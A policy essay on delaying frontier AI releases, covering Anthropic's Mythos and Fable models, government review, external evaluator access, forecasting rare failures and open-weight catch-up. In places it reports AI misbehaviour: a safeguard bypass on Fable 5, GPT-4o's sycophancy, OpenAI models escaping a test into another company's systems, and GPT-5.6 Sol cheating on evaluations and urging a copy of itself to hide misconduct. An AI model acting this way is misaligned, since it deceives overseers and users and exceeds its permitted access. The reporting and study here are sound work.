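Holding back Mythos Preview protected nobody if it was barely better than models already on sale. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills because an attacker needs both.

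Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who thought the two models were equally good were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

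It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data that its maintainers had already scanned with several other AI tools.

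Withholding the model therefore probably denied attackers some capability, because it stood out mainly at exploiting vulnerabilities. The benefit to defenders is harder to credit to the delay, since they mainly needed to search their code for vulnerabilities, and older models were already good at that. Anthropic could have paid for much of the same work with a model that was already public.

### Why the restriction ended

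Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began. It had different safeguards but the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed these to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

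Anthropic ended the restriction after nine weeks, less than the usual 90 days, because it judged these safeguards ready. It did not wait for the repairs. That is defensible if the safeguards work, since the public then never gets the ability that the repairs are meant to guard against. If the safeguards fail, attackers get the model while most of the reported open-source flaws remain unrepaired.

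Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with as many as one success every 333 hours. A popular model's users could spend that many hours on it within minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually, so it also kept records of all use for 30 days to help it detect and stop attacks.

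### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. It did so through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

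According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

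Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

This is mostly Anthropic's account, and the company had a strong incentive to make the danger look small. If it is accurate, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because anyone could have done the same thing with another model. Testing the other models was the most informative part of the 19 days, and Anthropic could have done it while Fable 5 stayed available. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it for repairs. Some American organisations got it back after June 26, before the public regained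 Fable 5.

The episode did show that a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, which makes early release less risky.

### Voluntary review

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) asks for access "for a period of up to 30 days" before a developer plans to release a model to other trusted partners. This period comes before even a restricted release like Glasswing, so the public could wait considerably longer than the 30 days people often describe. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers.

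An earlier draft of the executive order proposed a 90-day period. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the period to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The government soon asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it would keep testing during this preview,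 but it had already spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards. The government cleared a broad launch by July 8.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, he concedes that no single step created it. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, and any developer would have noticed the timing. Conner made the case again in October on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he asks which models the system covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

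OpenAI agreed to the request, though no law required it to. Conner also accepts that the government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model. But if a company does not dare to launch without the government's approval, the government is acting as a gatekeeper, even if the executive order calls the arrangement something else.

The government's review process for AI models is unusually secretive. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to see it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The court that ruled against the SEC on bitcoin funds could compare the agency's published decisions on two similar products, but nobody outside the government can do the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials spent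 the 12 days testing GPT-5.6 or whether the model was mostly waiting to be reviewed.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

In August OpenAI announced that it was pausing parts of its work on its next model, Astra, and slowing its release. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The framework requires safeguards for a critical model while it is still in development, which would explain why OpenAI paused some of the work as well as slowing the release. OpenAI had also had an accident in July, when models broke out of an internal test and into another company's systems.

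Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests that the delay may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason, though it did not say it was pausing development. In August, a few days before OpenAI announced its delay, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

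Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, approved of the pause. She argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. This is a better rule than a fixed number of days, but it depends on the standard not changing, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework during the pause. By November it had released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The release alone does not show whether the model had become safer or the standard easier to meet.

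### When Europe waits

American AI models have sometimes reached Europe late, a delay similar to the one Americans once faced for European drugs. Fortune (2025) reported that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was still unavailable in the European Union and Britain in January 2025, after launching elsewhere in late 2024.

The most systematic count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11% of these releases later than the United States or not at all, and for the UK the figure was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

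The study found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video seemed to face more trouble than text-only models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

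Data protection law does not require a company to get permission before it launches a model. Companies held their products back because they feared breaking the law, so most of these delays were not review periods, and nobody was necessarily studying the models in the meantime.

A delay can improve a product if the regulator has specific demands. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data in training.

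GovAI counted delays and looked for their causes, but did not measure whether countries that received models late suffered less harm. There is reason to expect a small effect, since around nine in ten models reached the EU on time and some of the delays were only partial. Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world for a while in 2024. Its web app reached the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build the model into their own products from the first day.

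AI models can also hurt people in countries where they are not on sale. A drug's side effects are limited to the patients who take it, but a fake video made in Texas can fool someone in Germany. If delays in Europe reduced that kind of harm at all, they would reduce it equally in Europe and the United States, so comparing the two would not reveal the effect.

Researchers would do better to look at harms to users, such as leaks of their personal data or dangerous medical advice. They could compare the rate of these harms per million users in the first months after launch in each country, between countries that got the model early and those that got it late. If waiting helps, the rate should be lower in the late countries, because the company has had time to fix what went wrong elsewhere. Meta's models would be the best place to start, since Meta delayed the most. The companies hold most of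 the records researchers would need.

GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than Europe's own rules. It found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. But developers restricted several models to selected organisations, and the American export controls then cut everyone off from Fable 5.

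## What can a delay reveal about a frontier AI model?

A delay before release gives testers time to measure what a model can do, try known ways of misusing it, and watch how it behaves in situations they set up. It reveals much less about problems that depend on how millions of people use the model, because those people do not have it yet.

### What appears only in use

Some behaviour is too rare for a test to catch. By the rule of three, 1,000 test conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 333. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, that rate would mean three million failures a day.

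Other problems come from uses that nobody planned for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. If such advice affects people's habits or mental health, the harm may build up over months. Like the heart attacks among Vioxx users, it would be hard to distinguish from problems that people would have had anyway.

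AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, can also influence one another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes incidents at OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Testing one copy alone would not reveal such attempts.

A developer can find some of these problems by letting its own staff use the model first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests based on them. But AI company staff are unusual users, and their use probably reveals more about how a model writes code than about how it treats somebody in distress.

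### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it far too eager to please, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with several other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

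The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the new version.

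The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

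Waiting without testing would have achieved nothing here. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped either, since another month of thumbs-up ratings would only have shown more precisely that users liked being flattered. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so a longer trial could have helped if OpenAI had followed the same people and looked at how their conversations changed. But it would have been quicker to test directly, by giving both versions a set of bad ideas and comparing how often each praised them, which might have taken a day.

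OpenAI had a small first stage, the A/B test, but it failed because the company was measuring the wrong thing. A slower rollout would have reduced the harm if OpenAI had also read what users wrote about the model. Releasing it to one per cent of 500 million users would still have reached five million people, which should be enough to produce plenty of complaints. However, the public outcry might have started more slowly because fewer people would have seen the same behaviour at once.

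Somebody had noticed a warning sign before approval, as with the worn parts in the 777's test engines. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy test and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early stage in which volunteers give the company direct feedback.

### How long outside evaluators get

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures on how long outsiders had to test models before release. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong. Many releases are missing because nobody published a figure.

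| Model | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 2 to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
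| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only GPT-5 came close to that. METR received an early version four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

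More time would have helped in assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, received a version of the model 12 days before the launch. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the normal safeguards. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

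The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left out those attempts, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and relied partly on other test scores to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR needed tasks on which the model could not cheat, so another month with the same tasks would not have produced a robust measurement.

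Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a longer test will repeat the same error. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it. A later model with a cleaner record might have improved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers cannot tell which is true before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

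### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Its example is the July accident in which OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face.

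On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto what it publishes. METR had less independence with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post.

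The deeper access soon led METR to question one of Anthropic's own judgements. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Outsiders cannot easily check the broader assessment behind this review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were themselves unsure how to interpret that evidence.

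OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations, each with a narrower task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
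- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses reward signals.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

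Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it has to involve the company before any serious conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

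Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also limit what it can publish. Apollo cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI cannot demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any cuts weaken its conclusions. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

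Staff are also scarce. The two largest teams with published numbers have six people each, while American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That should eventually produce more evaluators, but training people who can tell when a test is misleading will take time.

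Whether an evaluator most needs time, access or staff depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. An evaluator who has a good test but only three working days to run it needs more time. Finding out whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour requires access to its training and internal use, which a longer wait before release does not provide.

Evaluators who work inside a company while it trains a model need not delay the release. METR went further and separated evaluation from releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. The disadvantage is that a company has less reason to cooperate when it is not waiting for permission to launch.

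### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can also learn more from the same number of test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

In an ordinary test, evaluators ask the model each question once and record whether the answer is harmful. But a model's answers vary, so a question it refuses in the test might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues estimate that probability for each question, either by asking it many times or by calculating it from the model's word probabilities. They then look at how the probability for the riskiest questions rises as they sample more questions.

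Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the sample. It would then be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 questions, a chance of about 1 in 460, and about 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60. If Q(n) is the chance reached by the riskiest 1/n of questions, −log Q(n) is proportional to n⁻ᵏ for some constant k. Jones and colleagues estimate k from the ten riskiest questions in the test.

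They tried this on several Claude models, using generated questions about how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Those large errors must mostly involve tiny probabilities, because in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

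The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe AI model.

Using only ten questions makes the forecast sensitive to chance. The experiments covered samples at most about a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion questions is more than a million times as many as 900. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those the public will ask, but attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses.

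OpenAI has tried to make its test questions more realistic by running a new model on past conversations before release, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). The method gave better estimates of risk and made the model less likely to recognise a test. But past conversations cannot include uses that people have not thought of yet.

Forecasting therefore depends more on computing power and realistic questions than on a long delay. Releasing the model to a small group first could provide those questions, and the developer could update its forecast before admitting more users. Even a staged release with updated forecasts would not have prevented the GPT-4o mistake, because someone first has to decide which behaviour to forecast.

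### Why approval works less well for AI than for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. They think this works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, knows most of what might go wrong, and can see whether the company has done the tests. Frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions.

An AI model keeps changing after release, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each had needed the 20 working days in the European code, the reviews would have taken 20 weeks. New tools can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. A gatekeeper would have to decide which changes need a new review, and that is hard to judge in advance.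 OpenAI had expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be fairly subtle.

It is also unclear whom to regulate. Companies that build products on a model may lack the skill or information to test them. And if every product is slightly different, a regulator cannot combine reports about them as easily as it can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same pill.

Carpenter and Ezell's deeper worry is that nobody can list all the harms a frontier model might cause. Drug reviewers know to check for liver damage and have good ways to measure it. With AI, experts may be able to name a harm without being able to estimate its probability, and there may be other harms nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of American housing finance before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. More time helps reveal unforeseen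 harms only if testers use it to think of new scenarios.

Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs because harm from AI can spread across borders. But they worry that identical rules would prevent countries from learning from each other's experiments.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI in the future. They most value the link between tests and a veto, because companies test more carefully when a launch depends on the results. A 1906 law let the American government remove drugs from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, after better science and several crises. They suggest that AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter measures first, such as incident reports, registration of models and more standardised tests. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the argument,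 Carpenter (2024) adds that governments could try parts of the FDA's system without creating a whole agency.

Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a serious weakness. Drug regulators improved their rules after disasters, but if the first AI disaster is bad enough, there may be no good way to recover from it.

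## How long does delaying an AI release stay useful?

Withholding an AI model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until they can get it somewhere else. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because its developer cannot control who uses it. How long a delay can prevent misuse therefore depends largely on how far open-weight developers are behind the developer withholding the model.

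### How far behind are open-weight models?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first closed model that had matched Kimi's score on a general index of ability, Claude Fable 5.1, which was released around September 1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

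The more useful figure for planning a delay is 64 days, the time from Fable 5.1's release until Moonshot published Kimi's weights. During the other 29 days, anyone could already download an equally good model. The gap at release varies a lot between models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

The gap in hacking ability may be longer. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model they tested, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Claude Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

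The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on simulated attacks with many steps. The gap was broadly the same in December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

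Other tests have produced different estimates. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four on hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so defenders may have more time than the popular rankings suggest.

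Price also affects how many attackers can use an ability. AISI compared the costs of tasks that two models both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. But V4-Pro did much worse on long attacks, so it could cheaply replace only part of what Opus could do. GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

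Some attackers will want to run a model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Well-funded groups can use a new ability as soon as somebody publishes the weights of a large model, and hobbyists can probably do so within months.

### Does copying depend on release?

Most of these gaps are measured from a closed model's public release, but its developer may already have had the ability for months. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, and an open-weight rival takes six months to match it. If the rival does this by training on the model's answers (distillation), it cannot start until it has access. Delaying the release from January to April then moves the open-weight version from July to October. If the rival relies on its own research, its version arrives in July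 anyway, and withholding the original after that does nothing to prevent misuse.

Rivals may catch up by using released models or through their own skill, and there is some support for both explanations. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes help to rivals as plausibly the biggest downside of public release. Rivals can distil a released model or use it to speed up their own research. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains Z.ai's success more simply, saying the company is very good at building models and has worked on this series since 2021.

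Mythos 5 provides a rough test of whether rivals must copy a model's hacking answers to match its hacking ability, because Anthropic had blocked that ability in the public version, Fable 5. If copying were necessary, Kimi should have taken unusually long to catch up, but it took about five months, within AISI's usual range. Moonshot may still have learned from Fable 5's ordinary coding or from other companies' models, so this doesn't rule out copying altogether.

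Open-weight developers sometimes add their own delay. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4.

### How much time do defenders get?

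A restricted release has to give defenders a long enough head start to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. The time left over is the months until a comparable open-weight model appears, minus the months this work takes.

The table below uses invented but plausible times, in months, to show how much useful delay is left if the open-weight model appears after seven months or after four.

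| Software | Find | Fix | Install | Left after a 7-month gap | Left after a 4-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Business software | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| A program maintained by volunteers | 1 | 9 | 3 | −6 | −9 |

A negative number means that attackers have a comparable model for that many months before users are safe. Nine months is not an especially pessimistic guess for volunteers, given their backlog of reports from Project Glasswing, though Glasswing's partners could fix their own products much faster.

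The delay still helps when the result is negative, because some repairs will be finished in time. If volunteers spend one month searching for flaws and then fix what they find at a steady rate over nine months, they will have fixed two-thirds of the flaws by the end of the seventh month.

Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to work out what was wrong. Writing fixes faster therefore helps little if users still get them late. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks from the fixes for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using this method does not need a model good enough to find the flaw itself, so the defenders' head start may run out before an open-weight model matches the one they used.

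Events since GLM-5.3's release give early evidence of what happens when a head start runs out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little had changed more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stood by the argument, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive emergency repairs.

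The quiet month is weak evidence that releasing Mythos in April would have been harmless, because defenders had been patching since then. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because each one shows that somebody found a flaw, and often that a fix is under way, but not that criminals used the flaw.

A discovery in cryptography gave defenders a different kind of head start. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

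If that work takes until the end of June, they need everyone else to take at least seven more months to find a usable attack. That is far from certain, because two companies made these discoveries separately within months of each other. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected the attacks to improve.

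Defenders are already behind in protecting some secrets, because new encryption cannot protect a message that somebody has already copied. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

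### Why competing developers release too early

Developers may not use even the time they have, because each fears that another will release first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this as a game between two developers.

In Qi's main example, a model's quality after time t (in arbitrary units) is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves quickly at first and then levels off. Better models do less harm. The developer that releases first gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%, and both discount future income by 10% per unit of time.

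A developer with no rival would release at time 2.40, when quality is 91%. The best time for society is slightly later, 2.64, because the developer ignores the harm to others. But if two rivals both plan to release at 2.40, either can increase its share from 50% to 70% by releasing a little earlier. The other then has a reason to release earlier still, and their planned release times move back to 0.38, when quality is only 32%. Before that point, the model is so unfinished that it would be more profitable to release a good one second.

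Almost 90% of the lost development time in this example comes from the rivalry, and the rest from the developers' disregard for harm.

Qi's conclusion that both developers release at 0.38 doesn't follow from these numbers. If both released then, they would share the market and earn about 0.15 each, but either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and releasing second. It is more plausible that one releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. The public still gets a badly unfinished model early, so the main argument holds.

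The result depends heavily on how much the first developer gains. If it got 55% of the market instead of 70%, the first release would come at about 1.05, with quality at 65%. The race is therefore weaker when users switch easily to a better model. Qi also assumes that better models are safer, which is wrong for misuse because a model that is better at hacking is more useful to criminals. The example makes more sense if "quality" includes how well the safeguards work.

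A minimum standard solves the problem in Qi's model. If nobody may release a model with quality below 93%, the level a model reaches at time 2.64, neither developer can gain by releasing early. A fixed waiting period can make things worse if developers have to stop work on the model when they announce it, because they would announce sooner to keep their place in the race. With a wait of 0.19, the model would still come out at 0.38, but with its quality frozen at 17%. Qi notes that a delay may help or at least do no harm if developers can keep improving the model while they wait.

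An agreement could also work. If both developers waited until 2.40, each would earn about 0.36, compared with 0.21 in the race. But each would have to be able to detect and punish cheating by the other. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause when safety measures lagged. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

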